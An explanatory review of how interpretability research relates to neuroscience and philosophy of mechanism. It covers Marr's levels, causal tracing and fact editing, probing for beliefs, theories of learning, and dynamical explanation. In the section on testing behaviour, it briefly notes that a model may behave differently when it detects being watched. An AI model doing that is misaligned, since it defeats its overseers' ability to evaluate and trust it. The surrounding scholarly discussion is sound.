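The neuroscientists Marr criticised mostly recorded from cells. Their successors can also switch chosen cells on and off, which lets them show that a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that these tools have encouraged researchers to mistake control over a behaviour for an understanding of it. When silencing a circuit stops a behaviour, the experimenter concludes that the circuit "underlies" or "is involved in" the behaviour, which only restates the result with one of Craver's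 filler terms. Someone can know exactly how to trigger a behaviour without knowing the rules that a robot would need to perform it.

Parkinson's disease shows the difference between identifying a cause and explaining its effect. Patients move slowly because cells that supply dopamine have died, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their movement for a time. Dopamine is therefore causally relevant, but this doesn't explain why losing it makes people slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients implicitly weigh effort against accuracy differently, which leaves them less motivated to move fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of a movement. Suppressing those cells reduced that vigour. This was an ordinary intervention, but the experimenters needed the behavioural work to interpret it.

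Krakauer and colleagues think research on mirror neurons went wrong because it lacked behavioural work. These cells, first found in monkeys, fire both when a monkey acts to achieve some goal and when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers reasoned that if the firing reflects the monkey's intention when it acts, the same firing must mean that it understands the other's intention when it watches. But the experiments included no separate test of whether the monkey understood anything, so "understanding" was an interpretation of the firing. Studies of how well patients understand actions don't support the mirror-neuron account.

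The same mistake is easy to make with artificial networks. If a unit were active both when a model wrote a false statement and when it read about a liar, someone might label it a deception unit. The label would need further evidence, such as a test of whether the model's false statements were attempts to deceive or just errors.

Researchers studying how barn owls locate sounds began with the task. An owl hunting in the dark has to work out whether a sound comes from the left or the right, and a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Jeffress proposed a way to use this difference. Signals from the two ears pass along lines that delay them by varying amounts, and each cell in a row between the lines fires only when signals from both ears reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear 50 microseconds early, the cell that responds is the one whose signal from the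 left ear is delayed 50 microseconds more than its signal from the right. The position of the active cell gives the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed this in the owl, and Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone arriving at the explanation from recordings and anatomy alone.

Krakauer and colleagues also return to the kind of learning that Marr studied in the cerebellum. When something disturbs people's movements, they gradually adapt. Careful experiments have shown that this adaptation, which can look like a single process of correcting errors, also involves learning from rewards and using deliberate strategies, in proportions that depend on people's instructions and feedback. Even a perfect account of the cerebellar circuit would therefore explain only part of how people adapt. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that researchers should usually study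 a behaviour in detail before studying its neural basis.

### Three problems that interpretability shares with neuroscience

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels to language models and find that the seemingly easy answers don't settle much. Engineers understand the hardware, wrote the software and chose the training objective, but researchers still can't predict many of a model's capabilities from its objective, training data and architecture. The objective, predicting the next word, is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't specify what the model computes when it names a capital city.

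Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes that neuroscientists have already faced. They accept Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, but find that many studies stop once they have located a component that affects the behaviour. A study may identify a neuron without specifying what operation it performs, or map a circuit without breaking it down into steps. They name Wang and colleagues' study as a good exception. Neuroscientists knew for a long time which circuits were causally involved in speech processing, but they understood what each structure contributed only after they had worked out what computational steps speech processing might require.

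The second problem is that researchers often choose a level of abstraction out of habit. Some looked for meaningful features in single neurons because earlier studies had done so. Work on superposition then suggested looking for directions across many neurons instead. Vilas and colleagues prefer to choose the level whose parts best match the operations the task requires. For example, a listener has to divide continuous sound into segments. Neuroscientists made progress on how the brain does this by studying rhythmic activity in large groups of cells rather than the wiring of particular circuits.

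Finally, Vilas and colleagues criticise overconfidence in bottom-up research, which starts from the smallest parts and works upwards. Olah has described the aim of studying networks "without a priori theories". Vilas and colleagues reply that researchers always make assumptions when they decide which components to examine, which inputs to vary and which responses to record, and that leaving these assumptions unstated makes them harder to test. Bottom-up researchers also tend to start with small networks and simple tasks, and their methods may not work on the large models they want to explain. Neuroscientists once hoped that mapping all the brain's connections would reveal how it produces cognition, but Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered".

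These parallels are persuasive, but they come from a small group of people. David Poeppel co-wrote both this paper and *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, as well as the research behind both speech examples. A neuroscientist with a different background might have chosen cases in which working upwards from the cells had been more successful.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Vilas and colleagues' main example of an incomplete mechanism is factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers had used causal tracing to try to find where a model stores such facts. They add enough noise to the model's representation of the subject, "France", that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they restore the original activations one place at a time and see where this brings the answer back. The results pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. When researchers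 changed the weights there, the model gave a new answer, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They could also change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing had not located it, and the tracing results did not help them choose the best layer to edit. A successful edit at the expected layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because it doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the layer is necessary, or that editing a different layer would be worse.

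Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers misjudged what the MLPs do because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. With a full account, "perhaps" the edits would have gone as predicted. This is a conjecture, and another reading is also plausible. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes during recall, while an edit only has to change the answer somewhere along the way. The localisation could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to editing. On either reading, researchers could not tell from the information's location what would happen if they changed the model, and Craver counts knowing the effects of such changes among the main benefits of having a mechanism.

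### Four levels that constrain one another

To avoid such gaps, Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a capacity at Marr's three levels and a fourth, primitive operations. This level comes from a 1976 paper by Marr and Poggio, but later writers dropped it. The table shows how the levels apply to factual recall.

| Level | Question | Proposed answer for factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the model do, and why? | It completes a fact when given a subject and a relation, in settings where users expect true answers |
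| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It raises the scores of associated words, combines the scores and picks the highest |
| Primitive operations | What basic operations make up the steps? | Key-value memories, in which a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" supplies information associated with it |
| Implementation | Which parts carry them out? | MLP or attention layers |

The computational description can be exact. A fact is a triple $(S, R, A)$ of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), that belongs to some domain $D$, such as political geography. The task is to take $(S, R, \bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the missing attribute, and return a completed triple in $D$.

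In the proposed algorithm, one step raises the scores of words associated with France, such as "Paris", "Lyon" and "wine". Another raises the scores of words associated with capitals, such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo", and a third responds to the combination of France and capital. When the algorithm combines the scores, "Paris" has the highest because every step raised it.

Findings at one level limit what can be true at the others. If a transformer can't solve a certain class of problem, no correct account of its capacities can include solving such problems. If recall uses key-value memories, an MLP in the middle layers might contain them. Some vectors in the MLP's first weight matrix should then respond strongly to the subject, and the matching vectors in its second matrix should promote the subject's attributes. If they don't, researchers have to revise the higher-level descriptions.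 The computational description alone can't determine the algorithm, because several algorithms may perform the same task.

Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to separate a behaviour from the capacity behind it. A model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects may have an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to appear with animals in its training data. Failures can help researchers distinguish such possibilities. A model may fail to give a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt was badly worded, and a good account of the mechanism should allow researchers to tell the two failures apart.

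Their proposal is a position paper, so they don't test whether projects that follow the framework do better than others. Their example also complicates any claim that the study of behaviour has to come first, because they based the steps of the recall algorithm on earlier research into the internal mechanisms of language models.

### Testing behaviour across realistic contexts

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply Krakauer and colleagues' argument to claims about what language models believe, want or intend. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "propositional interpretability" for interpreting an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Friedman and Duede criticise one way of doing this, in which researchers list the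 features that a belief should have and then search a model's internal states for something that has them.

Much of this research uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations alone. If it succeeds, researchers infer that the model represents truth. But the probe may instead pick up a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Some probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later studies overcame many of these failures, but Friedman and Duede think a deeper problem remains.

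People can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Accepted claims guide what people do, fit together reasonably well and occur in many subjects, so they would pass most of the tests for belief. Philosophers distinguish the two on the grounds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. To tell which one a model has, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could make a distinction this fine.

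Friedman and Duede raise a similar worry about intentions. A model writing a couplet may settle on "hat" as its rhyme while "cat" continues to influence the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way people commit to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan available while carrying out the first, and that the second plan affects how they do it. The same internal evidence fits both descriptions, so they want to see how the model behaves in a wider range of settings.

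Friedman and Duede argue that the natural setting for a language model is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede also want tests to be severe enough that a model without the capacity being tested would almost certainly fail.

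Realistic conditions can matter even to someone who cares only about circuits. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. Prey distort only a small area of the field, but researchers used to distort it across the whole fish, which the fish treat as a signal from another fish. After other researchers tracked hunting fish and copied the small distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that the older experiments had missed. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 sentences followed a few templates, and ordinary text could likewise make GPT-2 small use parts that those sentences did not.

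Friedman and Duede's argument works better against attributing mental states than against mechanistic explanation in general. One can explain how a model picks "Mary" without claiming that it believes anything. Their positive examples also predict more than they explain. They cite the finding that a model's fabricated answers tend to read more like stories, which gives users a reason to check such answers carefully. By Craver's standards, this finding is a phenomenal model, because it leaves out how the fabrications arise. Friedman and Duede could accept that, since they mainly want to know when to trust and deploy these systems. But they also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. Evidence from inside the model could be most useful in that case, because behavioural tests are least reliable there. They leave room for such evidence, although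 they doubt that it will form the largest part of the account.

### The mechanist's reply

Mechanists can answer that they have always required an account of the behaviour, since the phenomenon determines which parts belong to a mechanism. Vilas and colleagues themselves cite Craver for the rule that researchers must characterise the phenomenon thoroughly. Krakauer and colleagues appeal to Bechtel, who holds that studying a mechanism includes studying how the whole mechanism behaves in its environment. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* likewise describes the goal of intervening on networks as finding multilevel mechanisms that link components to capacities such as translation.

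This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mechanists ignore behaviour on principle. The mirror-neuron studies and the incomplete accounts of factual recall fall short by mechanists' own standards. The reply is less effective on the question of how much behavioural work is enough. Krakauer and colleagues want it to be as fine-grained as the work on neurons, and a one-line description such as "the model continues the pattern" is nowhere near that. Marr also wanted to know why a system performs one computation rather than another, and even a very thorough description of what the system does may not include the reason. (Philosophers disagree about whether that reason would itself be part of a mechanistic explanation.)

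### When a theory of the task misleads

A different objection, from researchers who prefer to work upwards from the parts, is that a mistaken theory of the task leads people to look for the wrong parts. Vilas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Buzsáki, who points out that most words for behaviour are older than neuroscience and that "there is little guarantee that these terms correspond to circumscribed brain mechanisms". He would study the brain first and use the findings to decide how to describe behaviour.

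The study of hearing gives this objection some support. Gerbils, like owls, use the difference in arrival times to locate sounds, but with a different algorithm and different circuitry. Jeffress's theory described the task correctly, but anyone who used it as a guide to the gerbil would have looked for the wrong mechanism. Friedman and Duede mention a similar case in a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results depending on whether they looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours". Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at the board, but "mine" and "yours" may be more useful for a network that predicts both players' moves.

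Wang and colleagues' study supports both sides. Their procedure for finding the right name helped them understand the main heads, but it gave them no reason to expect the negative or backup name movers, which they discovered by experimenting on the network. Vilas and colleagues accept that researchers should work in both directions and revise their theory of the task as they learn more about the parts.

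A theory of the task can also go wrong because researchers base it on how people do the task. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends thinking more carefully about which behaviours need explaining before studying a model's internals, and gives the example of a language model that decodes a simple cipher. A person would apply the cipher's rule, so a researcher might search the model for a circuit that does the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest starting instead from the task the model was trained to do, predicting the next word. The model may then be selecting a decoded message made of words that were probable in its training data, and the researcher would need to know about that training to explain why the model decodes some messages better than others.

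## The view that networks are better explained by how they learn

The cipher example suggests that some facts about a model make sense only in light of its training. A third view of interpretability goes further and holds that training is what people can best understand about a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They teach such code to students, who learn to understand it. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone with the network could inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how those weights tell a cat from a dog.

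The code specifies an architecture (which units connect to which), an objective (a measure of error to reduce) and a learning rule. It also points to a set of training data. The basic learning rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the error, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it. For example, if a weight is 2, the slope of the error there is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Training repeats this step many times for every weight.

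### Why the weights might resist summary

Lillicrap and Kording explain the contrast between code and weights by compressibility, or whether a short description can do the job of a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, which writers of instructional books have long tried to distil, mostly without success. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable options, there are $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ possible games, so advice that rules out half of them leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$. The rules of good play are also "heavy tailed", meaning that someone who has learned any small number of them still has much to gain from the rest.

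The number of possible games does not by itself show that good play in Go can't be reduced to a short set of rules. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, also has an astronomical number of possible games when the heaps are large, but a short arithmetical rule gives a winning move whenever one exists. The argument depends more on the heavy tail, and the main evidence for that is that people have failed to find a short set of rules for playing Go well.

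For object recognition, Lillicrap and Kording have a better reason to expect that no summary exists. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often carry them, and no one could work this out from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many such facts about each. A network that matched them would have to store all this information. When computer scientists tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

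Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that a gas can be summarised this way because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience going back to birth. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works, except for simple functions such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves.

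They also concede that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" in which people could write a good network without training it. Researchers later met that standard for one small part of a network by building a curve detector by hand. Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small picks a name suggests another limit to the argument, which is that a particular behaviour may have a short explanation even if nobody can summarise everything a network knows.

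A more serious difficulty is that the hundred lines of code are short because they leave out the data. The same code could produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, so it can't explain what either network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, since they separate the principles in their description, which people can communicate, from the data, which people can't.

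### Explaining a network by what constrained it

In a companion to their paper on runnable models, Cao and Yamins offer a way to connect a network's training to what ends up inside it. They hold that people understand a system when they grasp how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. These factors include both its parts and the constraints that shaped it, such as the task it had to perform and the architecture it had to use.

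Their main example comes from V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 cells respond to edges at particular angles, and a short equation called a Gabor filter describes their responses fairly well. Anyone who knows the equation can predict that removing the cells for vertical edges would make the system worse at detecting them. But the equation doesn't explain why a visual system should have such cells.

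Olshausen and Field looked for the reason by training a single-layer network to pass on images accurately while keeping its total activation low. The network developed units resembling Gabor filters, although nobody had built them in. Similar units appear in the early layers of deep networks that learn to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. These layers predict the responses of V1 cells better than either the Gabor equation or Olshausen and Field's model, even though the networks never learned from brain recordings. Cao and Yamins therefore regard V1 as the front end of a larger system that has to recognise objects.

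The same reasoning could answer Marr's question of why a network that classifies photographs should detect curves. The answer would be that a network with this architecture could hardly recognise so many objects without curve detectors or something similar. Biologists can often only speculate about the pressures that shaped an organ, but researchers can change a network's task, train it again and see whether the detectors still appear.

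The demands of a task are a good explanation of why a network is the way it is only if the task could not easily have been done another way. If there are many different solutions, the one a network finds may be an accident of its history, and Cao and Yamins accept that in such cases there is, in a sense, no "why". They expect harder tasks to have fewer solutions, and call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, because they define a harder task as one whose solutions also solve the easier one. The principle also doesn't rule out that two solutions in a small set could have little in common.

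Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close this gap with a proof. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant shift, converts the activations of one into those of the other. Layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from differences of scale. Suppose that two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two successive layers. Then, in the earlier layer,

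$$\text{fraction of units that match} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number whose nonlinear responses the task forces the layer to use. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match. The reason is that a unit which replaces negative totals with zero has a kink in its response, and a linear map can't remove the kink. Other theorems show that, under suitable conditions, alignment at the final layer spreads back to earlier ones.

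These results apply to networks with little or no spare capacity, but practical networks usually have far more units than they need. When $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the theorem guarantees very little. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe evidence that training often allows variation. When networks are only just able to learn a skill, runs that differ only in their random starting weights can fall into groups that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. Cao and Yamins would expect such variation especially on easy tasks, and they advise against simplifying a task to study its mechanism. Interpretability researchers often do simplify tasks, so a circuit they find in a toy network may be only one of many that would have worked.

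### A mechanics of learning

Someone can understand one step of gradient descent without knowing what millions of steps will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of the whole process is beginning to emerge, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would treat training as motion, in which gradients push the weights through the space of possible values much as forces push objects through physical space. It would describe averages over many weights and examples and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

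Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose learning can be solved exactly. In a deep linear network, units add up their weighted inputs without setting negative totals to zero. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, from a suitable starting point, such a network learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs before the weaker ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.

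Theorists can also simplify a network by treating its layers as infinitely wide. This work showed that networks can learn in two very different ways, both of which also occur at ordinary widths. In one experiment, researchers trained a "student" network with 200 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the error fell. Someone looking inside the students for units like the teacher's would find them only in the first case, and would need to know how the researchers set up the training to understand why.

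Some quantities follow simple laws during training. One is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the error surface. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves at every step. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots further than the last. Overshoots grow in this way whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which here is 20. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

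With the right scaling rules, engineers can tune settings such as the learning rate on a narrow network and use almost the same values for a much wider one. Simon and colleagues also point to regularities across different designs. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, and as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. This convergence looks stronger on some measures of similarity than on others.

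These findings differ in how much they explain. The law relating a model's error to its size and training data is still a phenomenal model in Craver's sense, because no theory can reliably predict how steeply the error will fall before someone measures it. The account of sharpness explains more because it derives the limit from the learning rule. But the cases theorists have solved are far simpler than a language model, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general theory of deep networks that learn nonlinear functions.

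They also don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, because a mathematical theory of training would be too low-level to explain what a network's features mean. But researchers could use such a theory to test assumptions in interpretability, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations or that circuits occupy particular places. It could also help explain why mechanisms form, such as induction heads, which appear abruptly early in training. Interpretability also gives theorists specific findings to explain. For example, researchers found that small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic represent numbers with waves, and theorists have since studied why training produces this solution.

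### How a network came about and how it works now

Biderman and colleagues distinguish the question "why did a model do X on Y input" from the question of why the model developed that behaviour. The first calls for a constitutive explanation, which describes the parts at work in the finished network, and the second for a developmental explanation, which describes how the behaviour arose. The biologist Niko Tinbergen drew a similar distinction in 1963, when he listed four questions about any animal behaviour, concerning its mechanism, development, evolution and function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* applies the list to machines and identifies mechanism as the usual focus of interpretability research. For induction heads, the mechanism is how the two heads work together, and the development is their sudden formation during training. Their function might be to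 reduce errors on text that repeats itself. The question about evolution would concern the technical and commercial reasons why transformers became so common.

Once training ends, a network's history affects its answers only through the weights. GPT-2 small would favour "Mary" just as strongly if someone had typed in every weight by hand. The learning rule and training data can explain why models of this kind tend to get such sentences right, but not how this model produces "Mary". Nor can they explain why two networks trained with the same code and data, but from different random starting weights, may answer a question differently, since both networks have them in common. A full record of both training runs would explain the difference, but it would be far longer than the list of weights, so the developmental explanation would no longer be the more compact one.

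Data attribution, which looks for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour, can sometimes give a developmental explanation of a single output. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse two questions about attribution. The first is how much an example would matter if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and the second is how much it mattered in the actual training run. The answers can differ because data seen late in training usually has more influence. Only the second question concerns the particular network being explained, and even a correct answer to it wouldn't show how the network uses what it learned.

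Constitutive explanations have the opposite weakness. A circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same circuit, or how to prevent it from forming. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to some requests, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model. To keep the bias out of the next model, developers need to know which data and training choices produce it, and they can't learn that from a circuit in the current model alone.

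Knowing how a network was trained may not be enough for someone who has to rely on the finished model. A developer who knew how OpenAI trained CLIP might have thought to test in advance whether a paper label would fool it. But a user could not work out from that knowledge whether a particular copy of CLIP has the weakness or which units to change.

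## The view that some networks cannot be explained part by part

Someone looking for the units to change in a copy of CLIP assumes that some units, or groups of units, have their own functions. On a fourth view of interpretability, this isn't true of every network. People who hold this view often conflate two claims. The first, about networks, is that the parts of some networks interact so strongly that nobody can find out what they do by studying them one at a time. The second, about people, is that a description accurate enough to predict a network may be too complicated for anyone to understand, even if the network has well-defined parts. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone could study each gear in a billion-gear clock separately, but nobody could keep track of them all. Newton's equations for three stars orbiting one another fit on a few lines, but nobody can work out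 the path of one star while ignoring the other two.

### Systems that nearly come apart

The economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of when a system's parts can be studied separately. He imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. Over a short period, one can treat each room as if it were alone. Over a longer period, the rooms affect one another, but only their average temperatures matter. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

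Bechtel and the philosopher Robert Richardson treat decomposition and localisation, the strategies that Rabiza recommends for artificial networks, as bets that a system is at least roughly like this. The bet can fail by degrees. Suppose that two parts produce an output

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + k\,x_1 x_2$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the part is working and 0 if it is not. When $k$ is 0.1, each part produces 1 on its own and the two produce 2.1 together, so someone who studied them separately would be almost right. When $k$ is 10, each still produces 1 on its own, but together they produce 12. Removing either part lowers the output by 11, so the two losses add up to 22, which is more than there was to lose. The question of how much each part contributes no longer has a clear answer.

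Feedback makes a network even harder to explain part by part. Suppose that stimulating an inhibitory cell reduces the activity of an output cell. Now suppose that the output cell also excites a third cell, which excites them both. When the output cell's activity falls, the inhibitory cell receives less excitation, the output recovers, and the cycle starts again. The same stimulation can now make the output oscillate, although the inhibitory cell hasn't changed. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a single word, because each layer receives input only from earlier ones. Recurrent networks do have them, because they feed activations back into the same units.

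According to *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, much of neuroscience, including lesion studies and brain imaging, treats the brain as nearly decomposable. Anderson, in *Motivations for the Kohler strategy*, agrees that mechanistic explanation would suit such a brain, but expects the actual brain to be a massive network whose hierarchies cut across one another.

### When interactions dominate

Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that attempts to explain a system part by part often fail. They were answering Kaplan, Craver and Bechtel, whom they took to claim that biology has no viable alternative to mechanistic explanation. They hold that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both. Mechanists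 can either broaden their idea of a mechanism to cover these cases or accept them as counterexamples. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failures to contextuality, meaning that what a part does depends on its surroundings, and to constraints that the whole system places on its parts.

Some of the explanations that would take over are dynamical, which means that they describe how a whole system changes over time. The standard example involves moving both index fingers from side to side like windscreen wipers. At low speed, people can move the fingertips in parallel, both left and then both right, or in mirror image, together and then apart. At high speed they can keep up only the mirror-image movement. Haken, Kelso and Bunz explained this in 1985 with one variable, the phase difference $\phi$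 between the fingers, and one equation:

$$V(\phi) = -a\cos\phi - b\cos 2\phi$$

The phase difference behaves like a ball rolling downhill on the curve $V$. It is 0 degrees for the mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for the parallel one. The ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. While it is above 1/4, the curve has valleys at both values, so both movements are stable. Below 1/4, the valley at 180 degrees becomes a hilltop, and the slightest disturbance sends the fingers into the mirror-image movement. This explains the switch without reference to nerves or muscles.

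Other explanations use only the layout of a system's connections. Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and Euler proved that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. A walker who enters a piece of land has to leave by a different bridge, so every piece except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges, but all four had an odd number. The proof depends only on which pieces of land the bridges connect. Brain networks also have distinctive layouts, with dense local connections and short routes between distant regions, and some philosophers count explanations based on such patterns as a separate kind.

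### Connected cells or moving populations

Neuroscientists have their own version of this dispute. In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) describe it as a split between two paradigms. The Sherringtonian paradigm, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains cognition by what single cells do and how they connect. The Hopfieldian paradigm, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of whole populations of cells. David Barack and John Krakauer, who both spoke at the workshop that Lin and colleagues organised, favour the Hopfieldian view of cognition but accept that Sherrington's approach may be enough for reflexes.

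On the Hopfieldian view, the object of study is a space with one dimension for each unit in the network. If three units have activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. As the activations change, the point traces a trajectory.

A small Hopfield network shows how such a trajectory can explain something. It has four units, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the other three and takes the sign of the total. To store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), one sets the weight between any two units to the product of their values in the pattern, so no single unit or weight holds the memory. Suppose the network starts in the state (−1, −1, 1, −1), where only the first value is wrong. The first unit's inputs come to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it switches to 1, while the other three units stay as they are. The network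 corrects an error in any other single value the same way. The Hopfieldian explanation is that the stored pattern lies at the bottom of a basin of attraction, a valley that nearby states run down into.

Recordings from monkeys give this view some support. In one much-studied task, monkeys watch moving dots and decide which way most are going. The Sherringtonian explanation is that cells in one brain area respond to motion and pass signals to cells in another, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many individual cells in the second area don't add up evidence, even though their combined activity clearly shows the expected pattern.

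In another task, which required monkeys to remember images, the activity of cells in the prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions, or independent ways to vary, on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when researchers left out the cells' nonlinear responses to combinations of conditions. Such responses let later cells make finer distinctions. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. No weighted sum of the two can single out the cases where exactly one feature is present. Adding a third dimension, $x_1x_2$, which is 1 only when both are present, makes this possible, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

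Barack and Krakauer give wiring a secondary role in explaining behaviour. A window breaks because a fast, hard ball hits it. How someone threw the ball explains the break only by explaining the ball's speed. In the same way, they think, the connections between cells explain why a space has its valleys, and the valleys explain the behaviour.

### Are dynamics a form of organisation?

Mechanists reply that, by the mapping requirement, the equation for the fingers is a phenomenal model, because the phase difference is a feature of the movement that needs explaining. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, quotes Kaplan and Bechtel's complaint that such models fail to look "beneath the regularities couched at the behavioral level".

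Mechanists need a different answer for models whose variables do stand for something inside the system. Biologists had found that the body's daily clock depends on a feedback loop within cells. They expected the loop to oscillate but couldn't tell by reasoning alone whether the oscillation would last. In 1995 Goldbeter built a computational model which showed that, under biologically plausible conditions, it could continue indefinitely. The model describes a cycle in a space of possible states, as a Hopfieldian would want, but its variables correspond to operations of the clock's components. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this a dynamic mechanistic explanation. On their view, dynamics describe how a mechanism's parts are organised over time, and Machamer and colleagues had already counted timing as part of organisation. The four-unit network fits this description well, since one can calculate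 how changing any of its weights affects the valley.

This reply is trivial if it would work for any system, so it matters what would count against it. Suppose researchers divided a network in every way they could think of, including into groups of units and directions in its activations, and each time found that knowing what the parts did separately did not help predict what they did together. Suppose also that a model with a few variables for the whole population predicted the network's behaviour, even after researchers changed its activity to a new state. That model would describe causes without describing parts, and calling it an account of how the parts are organised would be empty. Showing that two networks with different wiring follow the same trajectories would not be enough to refute the reply, because mechanists already accept that very different things can play the same role.

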